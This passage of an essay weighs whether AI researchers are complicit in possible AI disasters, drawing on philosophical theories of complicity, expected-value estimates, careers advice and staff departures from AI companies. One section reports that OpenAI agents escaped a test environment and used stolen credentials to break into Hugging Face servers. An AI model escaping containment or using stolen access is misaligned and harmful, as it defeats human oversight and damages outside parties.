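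The size of a contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call its centrality. To measure it, they take all the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose again that the disaster needs 4,000 researchers and that Ana thinks every joining rate equally likely. If she joins, the disaster happens when anywhere from 3,999 to 4,999 of the others join. Those 1,001 totals are equally likely, and she is necessary only when exactly 3,999 others join, so her centrality is 1 in 1,001.

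If somebody would certainly replace Ana, her centrality is zero. If contribution depended only on centrality, the first half of the formula would be zero too, and since Ana doesn't want the disaster, she would deserve no blame. But Lepora and Goodin also count how close the contribution is to the wrong and whether anyone could reverse it, and Ana's successor doesn't change either. So she may still deserve some blame, but how much depends on how one combines these factors.

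### What a person intends and what an act needs

Neither Kutz nor Lepora and Goodin require a participant to want the harm. Victor Tadros gives intentions a larger role. In *Overdetermination and Obligation* (2021), he considers acts that individually make no difference to a harm but belong to a group of acts that together do. He rejects Parfit's 1984 claim that such an act is wrong directly because of what the group brings about. He suggests that intentions separate the wrong acts from the permissible ones. He also argues that a person's intentions affect whether others may punish him, make him pay compensation or use force against him in defence.

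Suppose two researchers do the same work on the same model, and the company could easily replace either of them. One hopes to use the model to seize power, and the other hopes it will cure diseases. On a view like Tadros's, the first might act wrongly and the second might not, although their work has the same effects. Parfit, by contrast, came to think that in such cases a bad motive affects only how much we should blame the person. Ana is more like the second researcher, since she foresees a danger but doesn't aim at it. If intentions alone make the difference, she doesn't seem to act wrongly.

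Budolfson, who argued that buffers absorb single purchases, has also asked what could be wrong with such a purchase if it changes nothing. A simple ban on complicity would forbid too much. Budolfson says in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that oil companies routinely commit serious abuses, and nearly every product reaches the shops with their help. If buying from a supply chain that includes wrongdoers were enough to make us seriously complicit, we could hardly buy anything. He proposes that the reason against an act grows stronger the more essential the harm is to it. He measures this by how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without the harm.

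Producing a can of vegetables may cause a good deal of harm through the use of fertilisers and fuel, but new regulations could remove most of that harm without changing the vegetables. Budolfson contrasts the vegetables with a skin cream whose makers can obtain one ingredient only by painfully killing innocent people. One victim supplies enough for 100,000 bottles. A rival cream needs no victims, but its factories use more fuel and supplies, so each bottle involves as much harm as a bottle of the first cream once we count the suppliers' misconduct. Most people think it would be worse to buy the first cream, even if one purchase changes nothing.

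Technology can change how essential a harm is. Budolfson's example is medical knowledge that Nazi doctors gained by experimenting on prisoners. In 1942 there was no other way to get it, so there were strong reasons against using it. Today researchers could easily get it by decent means, and he thinks those reasons have largely disappeared.

The danger of AI research looks inessential by this standard, because a company could build the same model more slowly and test it for longer, much as a farm could grow the same vegetables under better rules. But Budolfson adds that a harm becomes more essential to a product if the business plan relies on it. He distinguishes a sweatshop that chains workers to their machines from one that only pays badly. If Ana's company can keep up with its rivals only by skipping the tests that would make its models safe, its business plan relies on the danger.

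Budolfson is also writing mainly about customers, whereas Ana is a producer. He observes that Australians and New Zealanders buy meat much as Americans do, although their farm animals generally live better. He infers that producers and bad government policies, not American shoppers, are the primary cause of the cruelty on American farms. Someone who helps build a dangerous product can't use this defence.

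### Adding to the total

*Participation and Superfluity* (Wieland and van Oeveren 2020) defines participation by what people add to, without requiring a joint project. Most collective harms involve some quantity, such as carbon dioxide in the air, that does damage when enough people add to it. On this view, anyone who adds to the quantity takes part in causing the damage, whatever she intends, and this gives her a reason not to add to it. People also have a reason to add to a quantity that does good. Nefsky calls this view Simple Participation, and it applies to drivers as easily as to bomber crews. If the quantity in Ana's case is the power of AI systems, she participates by increasing it, whichever company she works for.

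The original version gave people the same reason not to add to the quantity however many others were adding to it. Wieland later changed this, using the example of parties during the Covid pandemic. A guest at a packed party takes part in spreading the virus and overwhelming the hospitals, but someone who goes to a party knowing that nobody else will come does not, and she has no reason to stay at home. In the new version, the reason not to join a group grows stronger the more likely the group is to cause harm. According to Wieland, this is because joining then shows more indifference to the harm.

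This reverses some of the advice that follows from other views. If the party is already so crowded that the hospitals will certainly fail, one more guest makes no difference, and someone who reasons as Kagan does may as well go. Wieland thinks the reason to stay away is strongest in this case, whereas Nefsky's reason to help is strongest when the harm is about as likely as not. So if Ana comes to think the chance of an AI disaster has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, Wieland would say she has more reason to keep out of the race, and Nefsky would say she has less reason to try to help by keeping out.

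### The pint, the banner and the quarter

Nefsky thinks all these attempts to do without instrumental reasons fail. She begins with Parfit's Drops of Water, in which a woman with a pint of water asks why she should pour it into the cart if the thirsty men will suffer just as much either way. A follower of Kutz answers that she would be doing her part in relieving their thirst. But if the pint is useless, it is hard to see how pouring it in can be her part. The answer makes sense only if the pint helps, which is what she doubted. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem.

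Kutz sometimes allows that a person can do her part just by expressing something, as a voter may express that she belongs to a political community. Pouring the pint could then count as a gesture of solidarity with the rescue. But the woman could also express solidarity by keeping her water and holding up a supportive banner. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the disconnect problem. We wanted a reason to do the sort of thing that would relieve the men if enough people did it, but she can satisfy this reason with a banner, which wouldn't relieve them however many people held one up.

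Simple Participation avoids the superfluity problem in its first form, since even a useless pint adds to the water in the cart. Nefsky tests it with a plainly useless contribution. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and the third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter raises the total from $15 to $15.25, which still buys three. The quarter would be just as useless if either of the others kept their money. But it adds to the money in the machine, so Simple Participation implies that the third walker has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this implausible. One might as well say that a fourth walker with no money has a reason to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers eat them.

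The disconnect problem also comes back. A single drop adds to the water in the cart, so the woman could participate by giving a drop and keeping the rest. If everyone did that, the men would stay thirsty.

### From helping to harming

Most of these examples are about people who could help, whereas Ana is deciding whether to join a project that may do harm. The objections don't all apply to her case in the same way.

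In one of Nefsky's cases of harm, villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A passer-by slips into the water to save him, and her body raises the level too little to matter. On Simple Participation, she has joined in drowning him, which gives her some reason to stay on the bank, even if the chance of saving him outweighs that reason. Nefsky thinks she has no such reason. This seems a decisive objection to counting every addition, however useless. It is less damaging to Kutz's view, because the rescuer does not intend to do her part in the drowning.

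Nefsky uses another case against Kutz. Somebody offers a woman fifty dollars to turn up a torture machine by one notch. Once convinced that the victim will feel no difference, she turns the dial. She may intend only to earn fifty dollars without hurting anyone. If so, she does not intend to do her part in torturing him, and Kutz's first step fails.

Ana could say the same about her salary, but her work is useful to her company, whereas the notch seems useless to the torturers. If she corrects a fault in the training software, the next model depends on her correction, even though she is replaceable and her successor would have made an equally good one. She also intends to do her part in building the model, since that is her job. On Kutz's account, she therefore shares in the consequences of building it, as the friend at the car shares in the damage to the flowers. So the superfluity problem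 has little force against Kutz here.

The disconnect problem also doesn't arise in the same way for a reason to keep out of a harmful project. If taking part in a rescue is only expressive, holding a banner can satisfy the reason to take part, but it can't satisfy Ana's reason to keep out, because she is still building the model. The problem returns only for someone who thinks that her work is wrong because of the attitude it expresses, since Ana could then express a better one by signing an open letter about the dangers of AI and going back to her desk. Wieland replies that what people say about their attitudes doesn't settle what those attitudes are. Someone who says she cares about the hospitals and then goes to the packed party shows that she is willing to be one of those who overwhelm them. Nefsky doubts that an act shows indifference to a harm if the person knows that the act can't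 make the harm worse, and the rescuer in the canal is a good example.

A better counterpart to the drop of water is that Simple Participation, in its original form, has no degrees. Ana would participate as fully in one hour a week as in sixty, so she would have a reason to leave but no reason to work less. Wieland's later version doesn't help, because the reason varies with the likelihood of the harm, not the size of the contribution. Lepora and Goodin's grading handles this much better.

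Nefsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on cases of helping. She thinks philosophers who feel no need for an instrumental reason have confused two problems. One is why people should avoid acts that together cause serious harm when they could still prevent it. The other is why anybody should avoid being a cause of inevitable harm. Williams's George faces the second problem, because the weapons research will go ahead without him. To show that the two differ, Nefsky imagines that a reliable machine will fill the water cart whether or not anyone pours. People surely have more reason to pour when the men's relief depends on their pints, but Simple Participation makes the reason equally strong in both cases.

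She is right that an answer to one problem need not answer the other. But Ana's case doesn't fit neatly under either. If a perfect successor is waiting, Ana is in George's position, but the outcome of the race may still depend on what researchers do, and her successor is one of them. Even George's harm is inevitable only because we treat his rival's decision as settled. If every chemist refused the post, nobody would do the research. So Ana has to ask both why she should stay out of work that will go ahead without her and how she and the others might prevent the harm. A theory of complicity can answer the first question without answering the second.

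### One company and its rivals

Hundreds of people at Ana's company intend to build a more capable model together, and each knows roughly what the others are doing. If that model causes a disaster, then on Kutz's account all of them, including Ana, are its inclusive authors, even though somebody else would have done her work and nobody wanted the disaster.

The companies share no such project, since each wants its own model to come first. Rivals can do something together, as two chess players do in a match, but the AI companies have not agreed to hold a race or accepted any rules for one, so their race is more like heavy traffic. If a rival's model causes the disaster, Ana is not one of its authors on Kutz's main account. Suppose there are five companies and the disaster is equally likely to start at any of them. Then she has only a one-in-five chance of being an author of it, although her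 daily work would be the same in every case.

Kutz could treat the race as a way of life in which people at all five companies participate. Gardner's account seems more exact here. If Ana's company releases a model she worked on, and this leads a rival to shorten its tests, she has contributed to what the rival does through her own company's actions. If the release has no effect on the rival, she hasn't contributed to its recklessness, however much she approves of the race. Gardner also accepts that a whole organisation can be the principal and its members accomplices, so his account doesn't require one guilty executive.

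As an alternative to Kutz's view, Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that a person's professional role can make her complicit, because the role depends on the principles that define the organisation. On this view, we would have to know the rules Ana's company runs on to judge her complicity. A job whose purpose is to overtake rivals before anyone can finish the safety tests would make her more complicit than the same technical work at a company that waits for the tests.

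All of these accounts are easier to apply to Dresden than to AI. The bomber crews meant to burn a city, whereas AI researchers don't intend to cause a disaster, and the one Ana fears may never happen. Complicity also requires a wrong to be complicit in. A company that exposes people to grave danger for no good reason may wrong them even if nothing happens, as a drunk driver who gets home safely does. Wieland compares joining a group that only risks harm to recklessness in criminal law. But the heads of a company may reasonably believe that if they stopped, more careless companies would take the lead. If so, they may be doing nothing wrong, in which case Ana is not complicit in any wrong of theirs. Kutz could still hold her accountable for the harm, since the friend at the car owes the gardener something even for an accident. For Gardner, and for Lepora and Goodin, her complicity depends on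 whether the race is reckless, and she and many of her colleagues disagree about that.

Suppose it is reckless, but Ana's likely successor would do 20 per cent more harm than she does. By the earlier calculation, she prevents 16 expected deaths by staying. Gardner would accept this as a justification for her work if it is her actual reason for staying. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be right when it is the only way to achieve some greater good, though the contribution remains wrong in itself. Kutz's steps imply that she would still have something to answer for if the model did harm.

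Wieland considers a similar choice. A group of people is pushing a boulder over a cliff onto a crowd below. They can move it without help, but somebody is paying anyone who joins in. He thinks a person may push if she needs the money to save ten other lives, but not if she wants it for a drink. Even in the first case, he thinks taking part remains morally problematic to some degree. He gives no method for weighing the cases in between, such as Ana's salary.

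## What do these views say about different jobs in AI?

Ana does capabilities research. Others do safety research, run the machines, publish methods from a university or turn the work down. On the expected-value view, we should judge each choice by the good and harm a person should expect to add by making it. On the participation view, taking part in a harmful project can be wrong even if one's own part changes nothing.

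| Position | Expected-value view | Participation view | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher at a leading company | Against, unless her successor would be worse or faster progress is safer | Against, if the company's project is wrong | How much of her work others would do without her |
| Safety researcher at the same company | In favour, if her work prevents more harm than it hastens | Divided, since she takes part in order to prevent harm | Whether her results make models safer or mainly more useful |
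| Infrastructure engineer | Against enlarging training runs, in favour of protecting models from theft | Against, if her systems serve the harmful project | What the systems are for |
| Academic who publishes methods | Depends on the method, but the effect reaches every company | Kutz's main account excuses her, but counting additions to AI's power does not | How soon others would have found the method |
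| Someone who declines the work | Depends on the alternative | In favour | What she does instead, and who takes the job |

### Five positions

The earlier estimate for a capabilities researcher was 800 expected deaths a year if others would do nine tenths of her work anyway, and 8,000 if they would do none of it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advises people to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It considers the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better is worse. The guide adds that someone who believes the work is harmful has a strong common-sense reason not to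 do it herself, even if it would get done either way. This reason is about participation, because it would hold even if her replacement were exactly as good.

The guide also quotes an anonymous adviser who defends taking such a job to learn things that will later help with safety. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more would raise their number by only 1 in 6,000. The adviser thinks the later benefits to safety are likely to be much larger. But such a fraction can still mean serious harm, as in Ana's estimate, which began with 1 in 5,000 and ended in hundreds of deaths. The adviser's case depends more on a separate belief, that speeding up AI now reduces safety only a little. 80,000 Hours is wary of arguments like this because people can use them to justify unethical acts, but it doesn't reject them outright.

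A safety researcher may speed up AI too. The guide's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many people regard it as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. Suppose a year of safety research speeds up AI enough to cause 2,000 expected deaths, but also lowers the probability of a disaster that kills eight billion people by one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 lives. The work saves 6,000 lives on balance, but if others would have done nine tenths of it without her, she adds only 600. Being replaceable reduces the good she does in the same proportion as the harm, so she can't excuse the speed-up by saying that someone else would have caused it and still take credit for the whole gain in safety.

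On the participation view, a researcher's responsibility depends on what she does at the company. One who trains a model to follow instructions clearly intends to do her part in building it. One who tests the model for dangerous abilities, and may advise against releasing it, can more plausibly say that she isn't helping to build it, although her tests may allow the company to sell it. Gardner would let either researcher cite the harm she prevents in her defence, provided she took the job to prevent it.

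The infrastructure engineer keeps the computers and training software running, and may never think about what the model learns. Her effect can still be as large as Ana's. Suppose there are five equal companies, and she makes one company's machines do 0.1 per cent more useful work for a year. The industry's effective computing power rises by 0.02 per cent. If progress responds equally to computing power and to labour, as the estimate for Ana allowed, progress speeds up by 0.01 per cent. If others would have made nine tenths of the improvement without her, her effect is 1 in 100,000, the same as Ana's. A 1 per cent improvement would have ten times the effect.

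Another engineer with the same training might protect the company's models from thieves. 80,000 Hours guesses that this is beneficial however responsible the company is, presumably because whoever stole a model could use it to cause harm. It also thinks that training ever larger models probably speeds up AI progress the most, and that work done after the main training run matters less. The claim about later work looks less plausible now, because companies teach models to reason at length after the main run, and progress sped up at about the time they began doing so.

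The two views can disagree about the academic. If she publishes a method that lets everyone do 0.1 per cent more with the same machines, all five companies gain, and the effect is five times as large as the engineer's. It lasts only until the companies would have found the method themselves, which might be only months. Every company gains equally, so nobody's lead changes, and any harm comes from lost time rather than a closer race. A method for making models safer spreads just as widely. On Kutz's main account, the academic is not complicit, because she shares no project with the companies, however much they use her work. If adding to the power of AI systems counts as taking part, then she takes part. She also can't take a paper back, and Lepora and Goodin count it against a contributor if her contribution can't be reversed.

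On the expected-value view, the value of declining a job depends on the work the person would have done. If she would have done Ana's work, she avoids 800 expected deaths a year, minus whatever harm a keener replacement would do, as in George's case. If she would have been the safety researcher above, 600 more people die. On the participation view, she has not taken part in the harm, but it is not always clear what someone must refuse to do to avoid taking part. Matuschak designs software and does not train models. In his notes from 2023, he feared that refusing to build anything on top of models might mean more or less giving up his career, because they would soon be everywhere. He wants to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime, but he wants it to come more slowly or more carefully. A designer affects the pace indirectly, since good products attract investment that pays for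 larger models. Matuschak was still undecided in the notes, but he thought that some harms, such as biased models, would trouble him much more if he were an AI researcher than they did as a bystander.

### The case for working inside

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) explains why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was taking a job at a company he considers dangerous. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic might cause such a disaster or play an important part in it, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway. He therefore accepts a form of the inefficacy argument for companies, but warns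 that people also use bad versions of it, for example when they just want to be involved.

He was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He raises the serious objection that most of the danger may come from systems that disobey such a document, in which case it hardly matters how well he writes it. He replies that a badly written one could also lead to disaster, that the boundary between obeying and disobeying is unclear, and that he is unusually well suited to the work.

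One argument for joining an AI company is that careful people displace careless ones, as George would by taking the one post on offer. This argument only works if the number of jobs is limited. But 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as a sign that they are short of talent. If so, a careful recruit mostly adds to the staff rather than displacing anyone. The shortage therefore weakens both Ana's excuse that someone else would do the work and the more respectable claim that she is keeping a reckless person out of the job.

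Whole companies can displace one another too. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but notes that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Seven of them left OpenAI in 2021 to found the company, partly over differences about safety, so the most prominent attempt to replace careless developers with careful ones also added a competitor to the race. Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work there depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world, because a person can do good work at a harmful organisation. But he starts from the assumption that an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so at a harmful one, the good she does has to outweigh that.

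Access is a better argument for working at a leading company. According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher there may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would elsewhere. Some research, such as studying how the newest model behaves before its release, is hardly possible without this access. But government institutes pay less and find it harder to recruit. If a company could easily replace a researcher, she may do more good at an institute that would otherwise leave the post empty, even if each month of her work there achieves less.

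Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made the case for working there in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. According to a summary by his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky says that safety work now needs more than theorists and policy experts, and that people with almost any skills can probably find a way to help. If there is that much to do, a new safety researcher is less likely to displace another one, which raises the expected benefit of her work, but it doesn't follow that she should do that work at an AI company.

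These advocates have ties to one another and to the industry. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that he co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. These ties don't refute their arguments, and Carlsmith admits far more against his employer than someone trying to sell a job would. But he declines to explain how he weighed the other work he might have done, and on the expected-value view his decision depends on that comparison.

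Staff can also object through internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation, but 80,000 Hours says that these will often make no difference and can backfire. It adds that hoping to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining. Employees acting together have not always pushed for caution. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 for alleged dishonesty, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave.

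The largest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the statement, according to *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, so a signature from one of their employees is poor evidence of dissent. A signature from a Meta employee is better evidence, because Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition to the statement the same day. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it.

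### The case against

A careful person who joins an AI company gives it her talent and reputation. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety. They may come to think alike or grow reluctant to criticise the company, and if it goes wrong, so will much of the field. He says he is simply accepting that he makes this problem worse. He also worries that outsiders will take his move as an endorsement, and he wrote his essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is. But far more people will hear that a well-known critic of the AI race has joined Anthropic than will read a long essay about it.

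Working inside an AI company may also change what a person believes. 80,000 Hours points out that employees have been selected for their belief in the company's decisions, so a newcomer who only listens to them will get a biased picture. Someone who joins because she thinks the company underrates the danger may come to underrate it herself, without hearing a good argument for doing so. Pay adds to the pressure, because it often rewards people for staying through the first few years, and some don't leave as soon as they think they should. Carlsmith expects to own shares in Anthropic, and notes that an employee with influence over safety decisions can directly affect the balance between safety and the value of those shares. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

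People who decline the job may still face this pressure. Carlsmith already held shares in other AI-related companies, as many investors do. But ordinary shareholders aren't asked to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

Limits on speech have been more visible. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Carlsmith says that Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, which he thinks was bad, and that it has since dropped them. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 current and former employees of the two companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Miles Brundage, who led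 OpenAI's team on readiness for powerful AI, resigned that October and gave constraints on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, and he may write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't publish roughly as much as he wants, he will treat this as a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer can get such terms more easily than an ordinary engineer.

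Several people at OpenAI have left because they thought they could not change it from inside, or have lost their teams. Jan Leike helped to lead a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. When he left in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Next Web reports. Staff on the team said they lacked support, and the team reportedly never got the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved it. In February 2026 OpenAI also dissolved a seven-person team that was meant to keep its most advanced AI true to the company's founding mission, though the team's leader said the research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed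 catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Some resignations are about harms short of catastrophe. The radio station KFGO reports that a researcher left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. The same week, the press reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

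People who leave in frustration have a reason to explain why publicly, but someone who quietly persuades her manager to delay a release usually can't talk about it, so public statements will make influence from inside look rarer than it is. Still, these statements show that even leaders of safety teams have sometimes failed to get what they needed, and a junior researcher should expect to have less influence than they did.

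### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI systems, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. In early October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who managed a safety programme.

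OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not describe the violations publicly or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

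A week after the news came out, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed, and he believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department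 to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message.

Outsiders can't tell from this why OpenAI dismissed them. The company has not published its evidence. The researchers know what they did, but not necessarily what their managers were thinking, and all of them have reasons to present their own conduct well. The case is therefore weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns.

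It is also poor evidence that safety staff have no influence. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, and in September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. The July statement, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, used the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. We can't say how much of this would have happened without the three, but they seem to have had some influence.

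Whichever account is right, the dismissals show how quickly an employer can end a person's influence from inside. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. Anyone who takes a job to be there at a critical moment should allow for this. If she has a one-in-five chance each year of losing the post or having to leave, her chance of still being there after three years is 0.8³, or about half, which also cuts the expected benefit of being there at that point by about half.

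The case could also discourage dissent even if OpenAI was entirely right to dismiss the three. Colleagues who don't know what they did wrong can't tell which of their own habits are safe. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were fair. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether staff now report fewer problems and whether OpenAI gives METR less access than before.

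### Implicated without blame

Most of the jobs discussed so far are at AI companies. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) ask what part AI researchers more widely, including academics like themselves, play in AI-enabled weapons. They borrow the idea of implicated subjects from Michael Rothberg, a scholar of historical violence and memory. Implicated subjects contribute to a system of domination or benefit from it "without being themselves direct agents of harm", and they neither started the system nor control it. Calling someone implicated describes her position without blaming her, and she can be implicated in one injustice and a victim of another.

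One argument is that even academics who never work on weapons contribute to military AI and benefit from it. The American military has funded AI since the 1960s. Large technology companies now contribute about a quarter of the papers at academic AI conferences, and some of them also work with armies and weapons manufacturers. Methods from this shared research end up in targeting systems and autonomous weapons, and the researchers get funding, high salaries and status.

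The paper denies that "basic" research is an exception. It draws on a study of the American defence department's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023. The criteria in some of these calls included building lasting relationships between universities and the department, or training students for defence work. The study concluded that calling research basic gives scientists moral cover while enlisting them in military aims. The word "safety" might give AI companies similar cover if researchers use it for work that mostly makes models easier to sell.

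The authors recommend refusing military money where possible and acting together through unions, petitions and strikes. They cite the Google employees who pressed the company not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse images for military drones.

Weapons are designed to kill, but nobody designs an AI system to destroy its makers, which is the disaster that Ana fears. The weapons also already have victims, with whom a researcher can show solidarity. Ana's disaster has none yet, and if it came, she and her employers would be among them. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want researchers to stop denying their implication, which makes sense where the harm is on record. But a colleague of Ana's who says he isn't implicated in a coming disaster may not be in denial, because he may simply think there won't be one.

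Rothberg's idea of implication fits the risk of disaster better than the disaster itself. Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. If the risk is real, a few companies already have that power over people who never agreed to it. This is at least close to what Rothberg means by domination, and it requires no intention to harm. Ana adds to that power and earns a salary from it. An academic whose methods the companies use is also implicated, as is someone who turned down the job but benefits from owning shares in the companies.

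Under this idea, each person considers what she can change in her position. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia expect more of a tenured professor than of a student from abroad, who may risk more by protesting. A chief scientist who could refuse to train a model would likewise bear more responsibility than an engineer whose visa depends on the job. The idea can't settle whether any of them should resign, because it includes no way to measure how much a person contributes or what she could prevent by staying.

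## What happens when every researcher reasons this way?

Ana's excuse may be true of her and equally true of each of the other 4,999. Economists have put people in a small version of this position. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, ten euros each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. They chose simultaneously, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice would die. In these groups 58.6 per cent took it, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

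By Kagan's method, each group member had a much better case for taking the money than somebody deciding alone. Taking it made a difference only if the seven others all refused. If 58.6 per cent of people take the money, the chance of that is 0.414^7, or about 1 in 480. Taking the money therefore added an expected 8 ÷ 480, or one sixtieth, of a mouse's death, compared with a whole one for somebody deciding alone. Yet if all eight had refused, they would have given up ten euros for each mouse saved, as more than half of the people deciding alone chose to do.

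Many members didn't realise how good their excuse was. About half put the chance that everyone else would refuse at 10 per cent or more, and the higher their estimate, the less likely they were to take the money. Some may have believed whatever estimate suited them. To check this, Falk and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which people could keep ten euros or give fifteen to a charity for children with cancer, and asked 87 outsiders to predict the results. The outsiders' estimates were close to the participants' own, so wishful thinking probably wasn't the main cause.

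In that experiment, 39.7 per cent of people deciding alone kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3 per cent kept it. When the groups chose again after learning that their donation had failed, the figure rose to 70.8 per cent, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed. In other groups, members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, and nearly everyone took the money once somebody else had. Learning that their refusals were useless made people even less likely to refuse.

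A clear moral norm may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take a deal they turn down. Their 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. The published version says only that the data are consistent with norms limiting the excuse.

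People can accept a norm and still break it. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let traders make money from deals that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one market, any trader could serve all the demand, so nobody could reduce the total harm by holding back. In that market, 83 per cent of traders tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. Only 16 per cent did so in a market where each person could trade just one unit. Traders judged such deals about equally inappropriate in both markets.

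In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse on 2,414 people in Germany, using more ordinary choices, such as whether to take a cheap flight or a more expensive train that takes just as long. In their preliminary results, more people chose the flight when reminded that someone else might take the seat on the plane. A reminder that the seat might stay empty and go to waste had an even larger effect. The two reminders describe opposite outcomes if the person doesn't fly, which suggests that some people care more about having an excuse than about predicting what would happen.

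The people in these experiments were giving up small sums, not choosing a career, and in the Bonn groups they couldn't talk to one another first. Ana would give up a large salary, her colleagues know where she works, and many of them deny that the work is harmful. It is also easy to misread why people behave as they do in experiments. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated a well-known 2013 experiment that seemed to show that markets erode morals, and found that repeated play, not the market, was responsible. So the experiments can't show how many AI researchers stay because of the excuse. But they are good evidence that some people go along when they think the outcome doesn't depend on them, though they would refuse if it did.

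### Two tables

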